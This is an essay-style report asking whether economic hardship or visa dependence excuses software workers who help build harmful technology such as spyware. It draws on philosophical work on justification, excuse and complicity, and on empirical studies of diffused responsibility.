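# Do economic need or immigration status excuse building harmful technology?

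## What is being asked, and the terms for answering it

People who help build harmful technology often explain that they needed the wage, that their right to live in the country depended on the job, or that the job was their one good chance of a better life. Philosophers and lawyers study such pleas as excuses, and have long asked how far pressure reduces the blame a person deserves for taking part in a wrong. Software work complicates the question because the people who make the plea often earn far more than those who hear it, yet some would have to leave the country within weeks of losing their job.

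In May 2020, just after the engineer Tim Bray resigned from Amazon over the company's conduct, the programmer Drew DeVault (2020) argued in *We are complicit in our employer's deeds* that the rest of the industry had the same obligation. He says that programmers are well paid and that a good one with a couple of years' experience can expect an offer within a month or two of starting to look. He concludes that hardly any are "trapped", or at least that few have a good excuse for not trying to move. He also estimates that employing someone costs about one and a half times their salary, so a company that pays a programmer $500,000 a year must expect them to bring in at least $750,000 that it would not otherwise make. In his view, people who contribute that much and could leave have only what he calls the Nuremberg defense, the plea that they were following orders.

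Zuyi Chen, a 23-year-old Chinese-Canadian software engineer in Chicago, described a different position in Tech Workers Coalition's *Tech Work Under the Pandemic* (2021). Chen had held two kinds of work authorization tied to the job, the later one an H-1B, the main US temporary visa for skilled workers. If dismissed, Chen would have had 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. Chen's family had moved to the United States about a decade earlier, so leaving meant going back to Canada alone, away from "everyone I've ever known". When companies stopped hiring during the pandemic, Chen was sure that 60 days would not be enough. Chen also noticed engineers on H-1Bs, including senior ones, "feeling weak in terms of saying no" at work.

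DeVault offers the reassurance that finding another job takes a month or two. Chen was allowed only two months to find one, and it had to be with an employer willing to sponsor a visa. But Chen's story only partly answers DeVault, because Chen worked for a legal analytics company and spoke of overtime and keeping quiet, never of building anything harmful. The interview is good evidence that the pressure exists, but it doesn't show what that pressure would excuse.

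DeVault's premise about the job market is also out of date. Andrew Duca, founder of a crypto tax software company, says in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) that people are now more afraid of losing a job and not finding another. DeVault had already softened his position in *Resistance from the tech sector* (2025). He still urges workers to unionise and suggests that they refuse projects that "aren't right", but he accepts that each person must decide how much risk to bear and that it is okay to do nothing for now. Both sides therefore treat hardship as relevant, but they disagree about who actually faces it and how much it excuses.

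### Three kinds of pressure

"I had to" can describe quite different situations. One is poverty, where refusing the work puts food, housing or medicine at risk. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, quotes a respondent who would take an internship "from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". The respondent may be exaggerating, but if the statement is literally true it is a serious plea, because few moral views lightly ask people to give up their homes.

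Visa dependence means that a person's right to live in a country depends on keeping a job with a sponsoring employer. It can put heavy pressure on someone with a large salary, so DeVault's figures about pay do not measure that pressure. A dismissed worker may lose a home and daily life with family, by a deadline set in law. How bad the loss is depends greatly on the conditions the worker would face in the other country. Some workers speak out despite the pressure. ABC News' *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* reports that one of the organisers, Abdo Mohamed, a data scientist from Egypt, had two months after his dismissal to find a new job or face deportation.

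Another motive is upward mobility, through a big salary or a famous name on a résumé. Someone who turns this down usually stays roughly where they were. Abdalla and colleagues asked respondents who would not change their plans after learning of a company's conduct why they wouldn't. About a fifth of them said that prestige and salary outweighed their ethical concerns. One wrote that "the benefits of network and growth opportunities outweigh my personal contribution".

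These pressures may deserve different verdicts because losing what one already has, especially a necessity, is usually harder to bear than missing a gain. It also matters whether the pressure comes from someone else's policy, such as a visa rule, or largely from the worker's own ambition. But real cases mix these pressures. Chen chose the tech sector partly because staying in the country after college would have required a job in a scientific or technical field, and a worker's first good salary may also be what keeps their parents housed. Knowing what a worker calls the pressure therefore helps very little without knowing what would have happened if they had refused.

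### Responsibility, and four ways to answer an accusation

Matthew Talbert's entry *Moral Responsibility* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several meanings of "responsible." A person is causally responsible for whatever they bring about. This can be true of a young child, or of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. To be morally responsible, a person must also have the capacities of a normal adult and be connected to the act in a way that makes them answerable for it. Blameworthiness is the degree to which a person deserves blame for what they did. A programmer whose general-purpose database code ends up inside spyware is one of the causes of the spying but perhaps not morally responsible for it. A programmer who knowingly adapts the spyware to follow a list of journalists is morally responsible, though how much blame they deserve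 is still an open question.

Circumstances can affect that last step. Talbert traces much of the modern debate to P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson thought that blame responds to the regard or disregard people show for one another, which is why we resent a deliberate injury more than an accident that hurts just as much. A frightened worker may do the same damage as an eager one while showing less contempt for the victims, but a person can also stop thinking about the victims because the pay is good.

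The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, sorts the possible defences by imagining replies to the question "Why did you hit him?" One reply is that he was strangling me, which is a justification, a reason that makes an act permissible, all things considered. Another is that he had goaded me all afternoon and I finally lost my temper. That reaction is understandable, so the reply offers an excuse, a reason to blame someone less, or not at all, for an act that was still wrong. A third is that a new medicine had left me with no idea what I was doing, which Gardner calls a denial of responsibility. The nearest term in Talbert's entry is exemption, which covers people of whom nobody could reasonably demand better, such as small children.

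Mitigation reduces blame without removing it. Someone who snaps at a colleague after a sleepless week with a baby still owes an apology, but most colleagues will accept it kindly.

A worker's "I had to" could be almost any of these. "The feature was trivial and my children had to eat" is a justification. "It was wrong, and I was terrified of deportation" is an excuse, or at least a plea in mitigation. Hardly anyone under economic pressure claims an exemption, and Gardner's discussion suggests that few would want to, because people like to defend their own reasonableness and both justifications and excuses let them do so.

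The difference between a justification and an excuse also matters to the victims, because a justified worker did not wrong them and a merely excused one did.

In *The Power of Excuses*, the philosopher Paulina Sliwa uses two cases to distinguish justifications from excuses. In the first, a villain will kill her child unless she compliments his hideous sweater. She lies, and the lie is justified, so it needs no excuse. In the second, a witness gives false testimony because the police have intimidated her, and an innocent person goes to prison. The threats were serious, but less serious than the years that person will spend in prison, so the witness acted wrongly, though she may still have an excuse.

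Sliwa is arguing against R. Jay Wallace, who holds that an excuse shows that the person did not really violate an obligation. On his account, a worker who pleads pressure must show that the choice was permissible. That seems too demanding, and also oddly generous, since a worker who succeeded would have nothing to regret. Sliwa's alternative allows for "wrong, but I see why", the verdict many of these workers are asking for. She counts poverty and duress (pressure from a threat of harm) among ordinary excuses, and argues that an excuse changes how others may respond to a wrong without cancelling responsibility for it.

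The border between justification and excuse is not always sharp. Gardner describes a fire engine that runs a red light on its way to a fire and causes a serious accident. Legal systems may differ on whether the driver acted rightly or only understandably. Marcia Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, notes that justifications and excuses both clear a person, and that theorists have found it hard to agree on how they do so differently.

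### Aristotle's storm

Workers who say they had no choice are usually wrong, for a reason Aristotle gives in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Standard Ebooks edition). He considers someone who throws cargo overboard in a storm to save himself and the crew. Nobody would throw away property for its own sake, but any sensible person would do it in that storm, and would do it on purpose. Aristotle calls such acts mixed but nearer to voluntary ones, because the person wants the act at the time and initiates the movement. He reserves "compulsion" in the full sense for cases in which the person contributes nothing, as when a whirlwind carries someone off.

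So the worker chose, and for Aristotle the next question is whether the choice deserves praise, blame or pardon. He says people sometimes earn praise for enduring something disgraceful to achieve a great and noble result, but earn blame if the result was trifling. They receive pardon when the pressure was "too strong for human nature". But he thinks a person should die rather than commit a few acts. His example is Alcmaeon, a character in Euripides who claimed that circumstances had compelled him to kill his mother. Aristotle finds this plea absurd.

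Aristotle also denies that attractive things compel us by acting on us from outside. If they did, he says, every act would be compelled, because everyone always acts for something pleasant or noble. A brilliant job offer therefore does not compel an ambitious worker to take it. It might still be a reason with some weight, if the end is good enough and the deed is minor.

Comparing the worker to the man in the storm is too generous to the worker in one respect. The man on deck, at least as Aristotle tells it, throws away his own property, while a programmer who builds a harmful product to stay solvent puts the loss on other people. Aristotle's second example is closer to the programmer's case. A tyrant holds a man's parents or children and will kill them unless the man does something disgraceful. That act may well harm other people, and Aristotle reports that people dispute whether it is voluntary.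 He also says it is hardly possible to lay down rules for choosing between such evils.

### Which work, and who is judging

A worker needs an excuse only if the work was wrong, so it matters what the worker helped to build. In this report, "harmful technology work" covers work on products ranging from the plainly wrongful, such as software written to defraud its users, to those whose harm is disputed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, says most people would agree that it is unethical to work for Big Tobacco, but his answer for Big Tech is "It depends". He raises the case of Uber under Travis Kalanick, where many employees knew about the company's conduct and stayed.

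Surveillance for immigration enforcement is a current example of technology whose harmfulness is disputed. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) covers a July hearing held by two members of Congress. Witnesses there described facial recognition, iris scanners and spyware that private companies have built and that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement reportedly relies on. They fear that the agency will use the data to intimidate people and discourage protest. Supporters of strict enforcement see this surveillance as ordinary policing. People also disagree about military work. Among the final-year students and recent graduates whom Abdalla and colleagues surveyed, 48% had no concern about their labour serving military purposes and 30% had some or strong concern. A worker who sincerely and reasonably thinks a product is fine has less need of hardship as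 an excuse than one who builds a product they think is vile.

The second situation is common. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 68 of the 181 who answered the question (about 38%) said that someone had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The practitioners judged for themselves what was unethical, so the figure includes privacy and accessibility lapses as well as more serious problems. It doesn't show how many of them complied.

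The verdict also depends on who is judging. Workers judging themselves know their own fears and savings best, but they also have the most to gain from a lenient answer. Vardi cites Upton Sinclair's remark that people struggle to understand something when their pay depends on not understanding it. A colleague knows the workplace and the options it leaves, and may have faced the same choice. The public mostly sees the product. When Elon Musk gave Twitter's staff less than two days in 2022 to commit or leave, some people online accused the H-1B holders who stayed of doing the dirty work. David Gray Widder, who studies the ethical concerns of software engineers and later co-wrote the student survey, told Vice that this was neither fair nor accurate, since fear of losing a visa, a mortgage or a family's health insurance can keep people from speaking up. He is persuasive about blame from strangers,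 who rarely know which of those fears a given worker had. A colleague who does know might fairly judge that worker more harshly or more kindly.

A court either convicts or does not, as Gardner points out, and it recognises only a short list of defences, though almost anything can count in mitigation when it sets the punishment. Everyday blame comes in degrees from the start, so a plea of hardship can fail in court and still deserve a friend's consideration. Much of the work in dispute is also legal, so no court will ever judge it.

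Whoever is judging, it helps to take the questions in this order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary:

1. How large was the worker's part in the harm?
2. Was taking or keeping the job justified?
3. What would refusing have cost the worker and their dependents?
4. Was the motive need or advancement?
5. Does the pressure excuse the work, wholly or in part?
6. What does the worker still owe?

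## How large the worker's part in the harm was

The size of the worker's part in the harm has to be considered before asking whether hardship excuses it. Suppose a company sells spyware to a security ministry, which uses it to read journalists' phones. Two of the company's engineers are on H-1B visas and would face the same 60-day deadline if they lost their jobs. One writes the code that copies the messages, and the other maintains the system for booking meeting rooms. They may be equally frightened, but the first engineer has much more to excuse. The second may have done little wrong and so may not need an excuse.

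Complicity means knowingly contributing to a wrong that others carry out or direct. Philosophers disagree about what counts as contributing, especially when the harm would have happened without the person's involvement.

### Parts that change nothing

Christopher Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, rejects two principles that most people take for granted, that a person is accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and only if they had some control over it. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a discussion of the book, describes Kutz's test case, the firebombing of Dresden in the Second World War. About 1,000 planes and 8,000 crewmen took part, and the firestorm killed 35,000 civilians, according to the post. Just as many would have died if 999 planes had flown. Each crewman could therefore say that he made no difference, and under the two principles none of them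 would be accountable for the deaths.

Under Kutz's alternative, the Complicity Principle, people are accountable for a wrong that they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference" they make. On his view, their intention to take part in what a group is doing together connects them to the wrong. If one friend buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese, neither purchase is a picnic by itself, but both friends can say "we had a picnic".

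Herlinde Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, retells two of Kutz's cases that resemble software work. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe they go into land mines as well as ordinary consumer products. Kutz counts him as complicit, even if he doubts the company's aims, because he keeps working with it. In the second, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university lab on research that the US Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that what she does there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

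Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on psychology, because some people can believe a comfortable story about their job for years without strain. She asks instead whether the story fits the organisation's rules and aims. If an engineer at a company that measures its success by the number of phones hacked says "I just build networking tools", that story fails her test, however sincerely the engineer believes it.

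In *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations*, Michael Skerker (2013) objects that Kutz blames too many people. Skerker argues that in a big organisation with sealed-off departments, a member shares responsibility for a particular collective action only if they intended to contribute to it. Without this limit, he says, Kutz's theory can offer little more than a warning about joining any such organisation. He has a point about employees who had no idea what another department was doing. But his standard could be very lenient towards someone who knew what the product did, built it for the money and wanted nothing to do with its use. Many workers who plead need would describe themselves that way.

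Other philosophers drop the shared intention and require a causal contribution. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that a person is complicit if they voluntarily do something that contributes to another's wrongdoing and know, or should know, that it does. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop, and an engineer can contribute to surveillance in the same way. Gregory Mellema also requires a contributing action in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016). Brian Lawson, in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (2013), agrees with Kutz that knowing participation is enough for blame even if it contributes nothing.

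Lepora and Goodin argue that a causal view need not excuse the Dresden crews. They judge an act by what a person could expect beforehand, and count a contribution as "potentially essential" if it would have made the difference in some likely turn of events. When four marksmen hit a prisoner's heart at the same moment, none of them makes a difference, but any one of them would have if the other guns had jammed. A back-up assassin is complicit even when the first shot kills. By the same reasoning, an engineer who spends a month on call for the spyware's servers is complicit even if no call comes.

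They also observe that in ordinary bombing raids each pilot usually does make things worse, because some people die who would otherwise have lived. Much technological harm is more like an ordinary raid than a firestorm, since slightly better spyware gets into slightly more phones. So the dispute with Kutz matters less for software workers than it first appears. It mainly concerns people who join in willingly but whose work could not have helped the harmful product.

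### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Once a person counts as complicit, the next thing to settle is how much blame they deserve. Lepora and Goodin answer with a formula, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book that uses technology examples, gives in algebra:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the *pro tanto* blame a person deserves for the complicit act, meaning the blame before other considerations are taken into account. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Craig Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) explain that such a person has a case to answer but may not be blameworthy overall, for example if they had a good enough justification.

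The badness factor (BF) measures how bad the main wrong was, not how wicked the main wrongdoer was. Lepora and Goodin illustrate the difference with a case in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman. Jim shoots her, which is worse than what Sam does, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress.

The responsibility factor (RF) combines how voluntary the worker's contribution was, the worker's knowledge that they were contributing, and their knowledge that what they contributed to was wrong. If any of the three is missing entirely, the factor is zero.

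The contribution factor (CF) has more parts than the other factors, and the main one is centrality. If a wrong could come about in several ways, centrality is the combined probability of the ways that would need this person's contribution, divided by the combined probability of all the ways. CF also depends on how many further steps and choices lay between the contribution and the harm, whether anyone could reverse the contribution, and when it was made. A person scores higher for helping to make the plan than for only following it, and also scores higher for adapting their work to help the plan succeed.

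Shared purpose (SP) measures how much the person's aims overlapped with the wrongdoer's, how strongly the person held those shared aims, and how much the aims guided what they did. A person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, but sharing it makes their complicity worse.

Pressure reduces blame by making a worker's contribution less voluntary. Because RF multiplies both halves of the formula, a contribution that was not voluntary at all earns no blame, however large it was. The summary clears a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. It does not clear an engineer who helps build an oppressive system because her employer threatens to fire her, and it counts her as complicit. Most workers in this dispute were freer than the teller but not completely free. Pressure reduces their blame only partly, and even after a large reduction, a worker who played a large part in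 a grave wrong can deserve more blame than one who played a small part under no pressure.

The formula doesn't make pressure count for less as the wrong gets worse, so Jim, who killed someone, gets the same complete relief as the bank teller. It also doesn't allow for Aristotle's exception for the worst acts. Its second half ignores how bad the wrong is, so read literally, hoping that a petty fraud succeeds adds as much blame as hoping that a massacre succeeds. The formula is more useful as a list of things to check than as a calculation.

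### Four people on the spyware project

Norman Schultz offers a simpler test in *Moral Decision-Making for a Job Search* (2025). His clear cases of legal jobs that nobody should take are those that harm people, require intentional deception and play a "key role" in a morally troubling industry. A role is key if it fundamentally helps to make the industry what it is. An engineer who designs landmines has such a role, but a receptionist at a munitions company doesn't. If we condemned the receptionist, Schultz says, we would also have to condemn the shop that sells the company printer paper and the postal worker who delivers its mail.

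At the spyware company, the designer who worked out how the product would find journalists' sources plainly has a key role. The product usually does its harm through that feature, with few steps between the feature and the victims. The designer may even be more than an accomplice. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* describes consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people, and classes them as co-principals, people whose acts are part of the wrong itself. Lepora and Goodin write in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a précis of their book, that each co-principal "bears the full responsibility". If managers drew up the feature and the designer only built it, the designer had a smaller part in the planning. But the book imagines two scientists who work on a nuclear bomb, one who helps to form the plan and one who does a technical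 job purely for pay, and it treats both as complicit.

It is harder to judge the part played by a maintainer who runs the login and storage service for all the company's products. The spyware needs that service, but so does the harmless backup software the company also sells, and many other people's decisions come between the maintainer's work and a hacked phone. Schultz's test gives no clear answer here. The formula works better because it allows for degrees. Under it, the maintainer's contribution is real but distant, and it grows if the maintainer starts tuning the storage to hold intercepted messages. Kutz would probably compare the maintainer to his engineer with the control modules, and call both complicit if they knew what their work contributed to.

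The maintainer can also become complicit while doing the same work. Garrath Williams (2018), in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, points out that doing one's job in a decent institution helps to sustain something worthwhile, but can become complicity when others betray the institution's purpose. A maintainer who joined when the company sold only backup software did nothing wrong by joining, but that does not excuse upgrades they made after learning about the ministry.

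The data labeller marks thousands of sample messages as "press" or "not press" so that the software can learn to tell them apart. The labels may be indispensable as a whole, but each labeller's share is small, and the task may give no hint of its purpose. If the instructions say "flag anyone who talks to reporters", the labeller knows enough to be complicit, though the contribution is still small. Labellers may also be victims. According to an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, OpenAI denied accountability for the low pay and poor conditions of people who filtered traumatic content from ChatGPT, on the grounds that it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor.

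The receptionist contributes very little to the spying, and would need only a slight excuse for it. But a receptionist might know about the journalists and say nothing. Thomas Aquinas listed silence among nine ways to be complicit, and Mellema's *Professional Ethics and Complicity in Wrongdoing* (2008) applies the list to modern workplaces. Commanding a wrong, advising on it, consenting to it and taking part in it normally make a person responsible for the result. Flattering or sheltering the wrongdoer usually does not, and neither does keeping silent or failing to prevent or denounce the wrong. Failing to prevent a wrong counts as complicity only if the person could have prevented it and had a duty to. That could apply to a security reviewer with the power to block a release, but hardly to the receptionist. Mellema thinks people with these lesser connections may still be tainted, an idea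 he takes from the philosopher Anthony Appiah. On Appiah's account, it may be appropriate for them to feel shame, but not guilt.

Mellema also distinguishes enabling a harm from facilitating it. A person enables a harm if the main wrongdoer's actions would not have produced it without that person's involvement, and facilitates it if their involvement only makes it more likely. *An ethical defense of safer supply* uses a looser version of enabling, under which a person who sells a gun to a murderer is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere. The looser version seems closer to how people judge a designer whose employer could have hired someone else, though a willing replacement may still matter to whether taking the job was justified.

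### What the worker knew

A worker who could not have known about the journalists is not complicit, and so doesn't need hardship as an excuse. But Lepora and Goodin also hold people to what they could and should have known, meaning what was possible to find out and worth the time and effort. Stanbury and colleagues give two examples from commercial fertility clinics. A doctor who encourages an add-on treatment without learning that it doesn't work, when any professional in that role should know, is wilfully ignorant, while a doctor whose supplier hid the bad results in internal documents is ignorant without fault. An engineer who never asked who the customers were resembles the first doctor, at least if asking was safe.

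Engineers build large software systems from modules so that each person can work on one without knowing what goes on inside the others, which makes it easy for them not to ask how their work will be used. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who work on AI and found that they readily acknowledged possible harms but almost always thought someone else should deal with them. One researcher, whose method could improve almost any machine-learning model, could think of no concerns about its uses beyond the ways people can abuse machine learning in general. Another participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to make gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demos thought the client who puts the service into use was ultimately responsible.

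Workers tended to think harm became more visible closer to the finished product, but even those working close to it found ways to distance themselves from the harm. A technical lead who built virtual-reality services for defence clients said that programme managers acted as a buffer, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

The sample was small, all but one of the participants were men, and the researchers found some of them through existing contacts, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are. It is more useful as evidence of what the participants knew. The translation engineer knew that the output could be biased but didn't think it was his job to fix it. Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he believed to be a fact, not making an excuse. In cases like his, modular work removes the feeling of responsibility but not the knowledge that Lepora and Goodin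 require. When people outside work asked another participant whether he was helping drones to kill people, he felt he could not deny it, since militaries had used AI for that.

One woman in the study, whose team had been asked by a client for "object tracking", watched the training videos and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. She realised that the system would report people as idle when they were taking a break. Her team quietly neglected the project until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person who inspected the footage. If she had finished the job after seeing it, she would have been more to blame than colleagues who never opened the files, unless they had avoided the files on purpose.

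Some workers ask how their work is used and get no answer. One participant could not find out whether the US Army used the framework they worked on, and wanted their employer to tell them. That participant is less at fault than someone who prefers not to know. However, the participant has been warned that the answer may be unwelcome.

### Equal guilt and vanishing guilt

A company's workers are rarely all equally to blame for a harmful product, though people who see only the product tend to blame them alike. Equal blame suits some groups, such as Skerker's example of the senators who assassinated Julius Caesar. Each joined the group to kill him, so one who inflicted only a minor wound is as much an assassin as the rest. People join companies for many reasons, and some never learn what the next department makes. Even Kutz's principle, which applies to so many people, doesn't make them equally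 guilty. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* argues that nobody should accuse an individual crewman in the bombing of Dresden of homicide, but that he owes the dead regret, remembrance and an honest look at himself.

The opposite mistake is to divide the blame among so many people that nobody has any. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), the same thing happens inside organisations when responsibility is shared across so many roles, teams and levels of management that outsiders cannot identify who is answerable. This is a serious obstacle for a regulator or a victim looking for someone to hold to account, but it doesn't show that nobody did wrong. An engineer who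 knowingly built the tool that reads journalists' messages is aware of their own part in it, even if no investigator ever identifies them.

It is also a mistake to divide the blame by the number of people involved, because adding a ninth engineer to a team of eight does not make the other eight's code any less harmful. Even if blame were divided equally, each person's share could still be large. In the bombing of Dresden, 35,000 deaths divided among 8,000 crewmen would be more than four deaths each.

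Subordinates can be to blame even when the people in charge are too. Skerker holds that senior people can share responsibility for what their subordinates do when orders from above created the conditions for it. Mellema describes a supervisor who orders an assistant to pass inside information to favoured clients. He thinks the supervisor is arguably more to blame, but that the assistant is also guilty for carrying out the order.

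## Whether taking the job was justified

If taking the job was permissible, the worker needs no excuse, however frightened or poor they were. Whether it was permissible should therefore be settled before asking if pressure excuses the worker.

Some workers claim that taking the job was permissible because it would otherwise have gone to someone worse, because their family depended on it, or because they could do more good with the salary or from inside the company. Most of these reasons don't depend on economic need or immigration status.

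### George the chemist

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, describes a case that combines several of them. George has just finished a PhD in chemistry and cannot find work. Poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife supports the family, they have small children, and the strain is harming all of them, especially the children. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. He admits that he is helping George partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

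A utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall consequences, would say that George should take the job. If he does, his family is better off and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thinks utilitarians must find this answer obviously right. They could try to avoid it by counting George's misery in a job he despises. But if taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, his feeling that he has done wrong is mistaken, and Williams argues that utilitarians cannot consistently give a mistaken feeling much weight.

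Williams objects to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. That idea would make George responsible for his rival's zealous work if George refused the job. Williams thinks people have a special responsibility for their own actions that they do not have for the actions of others. People also build their lives around certain commitments, he argues, and opposing chemical weapons can be one of them. He says it is absurd to demand that George set his commitment aside because someone else's plans have changed which choice has the best consequences. He calls this demand an attack on George's integrity because it cuts George off from the convictions behind his actions.

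Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George, but he doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and the soldiers' captain offers to free nineteen if a visiting botanist will shoot one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that the botanist should shoot.

The argument gives George a good reason to refuse. It is less useful for judging workers who accept, because it depends on George's convictions and leaves out the people the weapons might kill. A chemist with no opinion about weapons could take the job without losing his integrity, so if he does wrong, it must be because of what the work does to others.

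The older chemist's argument is also weaker for anyone who needs the job. George's taking it would help the potential victims only if he worked less zealously than his rival for as long as he stayed. But a man in poor health, with children to feed and no other offers, has strong reason to impress his employer.

### "Someone else would do it"

The older chemist appeals to replaceability, the claim that someone else would do the work if this worker refused, so refusing changes little. William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defends this claim, starting with good jobs. If Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker and the next applicant would save nine, her taking the job saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill then applies the same reasoning to harmful jobs. If Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer and causes no more emissions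 than her replacement would have, she has made nobody worse off by taking the job. If she causes fewer, everyone gains slightly. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

Only part of this argument applies to a worker who keeps the salary. MacAskill asks which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, and Sophie takes the engineering job to give money away. He warns against confusing people like her with people who join the same company for selfish reasons. He also refuses to defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, though he classes work in the arms industry as controversial rather than reprehensible.

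The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, objects that replaceability cannot set that limit by itself, since another hit man may well be willing to do the job. In a comment on the post, Richard Yetter Chappell suggests drawing the line at inherently immoral acts, such as gross violations of rights. That seems a better line than reputation or legality. It would let the petrochemical engineer appeal to replaceability, but not the engineer who breaks into journalists' phones.

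80,000 Hours, the careers organisation of which MacAskill was president, had used replaceability as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. In 2015 it apologised, in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, for sometimes having presented a misleadingly simple view. It pointed out that if a hit man is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first, even though they would have died anyway. Most moral theories that look beyond consequences distinguish between doing a wrong and letting someone else do it.

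Refusing the job also usually makes some difference. 80,000 Hours notes that an employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and that the person who gets the offer is usually the best candidate, so a replacement will probably do the job less well. If the job is harmful, a less able replacement will do less harm to the victims.

Suppose that an engineer's work over a year would get the spyware company's product into 100 more phones. If she refuses the job, there is a one-in-five chance that the company leaves the post empty for the year and reaches none of them. Otherwise it hires its second choice, who is less skilled and reaches 75. Without her, the company can expect to reach 0.8 × 75 = 60 phones, so her refusal spares 40 on average. "Someone else would have done it" is true of 60% of her output, but she is still responsible for the other 40 phones. For her refusal to make no difference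 on average, the second choice would have to be good enough to reach 125. George's rival might be that effective, but a worker needs some evidence before assuming that the next candidate is. If the post had stood empty for months before she applied, that would be evidence against the assumption.

Schultz, who discusses the excuse among several common rationalisations, adds that refusals raise the employer's costs, because when fewer people are willing to do a job, the employer must pay more or give up on it. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) offer evidence for this in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*. They combined ratings of how immoral various industries are with Swiss labour market data, and found that the industries people consider immoral pay more, even after controlling for many features of the workers and jobs. Because industries differ in other ways too, the researchers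 also set up labour markets in a laboratory. Some participants did work that required them to make a dishonest statement and reduced donations to good causes, while others did almost identical work without the dishonesty or harm. The dishonest work again paid more. The reluctance of many people evidently raises wages, though one person's refusal will hardly affect them. Schneider and colleagues also mention that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

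Some of their results support the older chemist. The people who ended up in immoral work tended to be those who minded acting immorally the least, so a scrupulous person who refuses may well make room for someone with fewer scruples. In a second experiment, they fixed the total number of jobs so that refusing one could not reduce the amount of harmful work. Anyone hired could choose to reduce the harm at some cost to themselves, but participants with stronger moral concerns still tended to stay away. This is close to Williams's view that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, though a strict utilitarian would call it squeamish.

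### Eight people and eight mice

People can also become replaceable because they believe they are. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested how people behave when they doubt that their own choice will decide the outcome. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. They had read a description of the killing and watched a video of it, and 46.0% took the money.

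The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Everyone chose at the same time, and anyone who chose the money got €10 whatever the others did. But if even one member took it, all eight mice died. In this version 58.6% took the money, and every mouse in every group died. The less likely people thought it that their own choice would be decisive, the more likely they were to choose the money. (These were surplus laboratory animals that would normally have died anyway, so the experiment actually saved some of them. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

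The researchers found the same result when they replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled a joint donation of €120, 58.3% kept the money. When the groups learned that they had lost the donation and chose again, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points, but they barely rose among people deciding alone. In another version, group members chose in turn and could see what the others had done. Once someone had cancelled the donation, almost everyone after them took the money.

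Most people in the groups were right to think that refusing would probably achieve nothing, but their reasoning helped make that true. Falk and colleagues estimate that if each person had been deciding alone about eight mice, only 8.9% would have taken the money. By that estimate, if group members had chosen as if everything depended on them, all eight would have refused in about 47% of groups (0.911^8) and saved their mice, but no group did.

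The estimate depends on a statistical model of how much people minded the killing, and a student with €10 at stake is not in George's position. The experiment also makes refusal look more futile than it usually is in software. One person accepting was enough to do all the damage in the experiment, whereas a company that needs eight engineers and finds only seven is usually set back.

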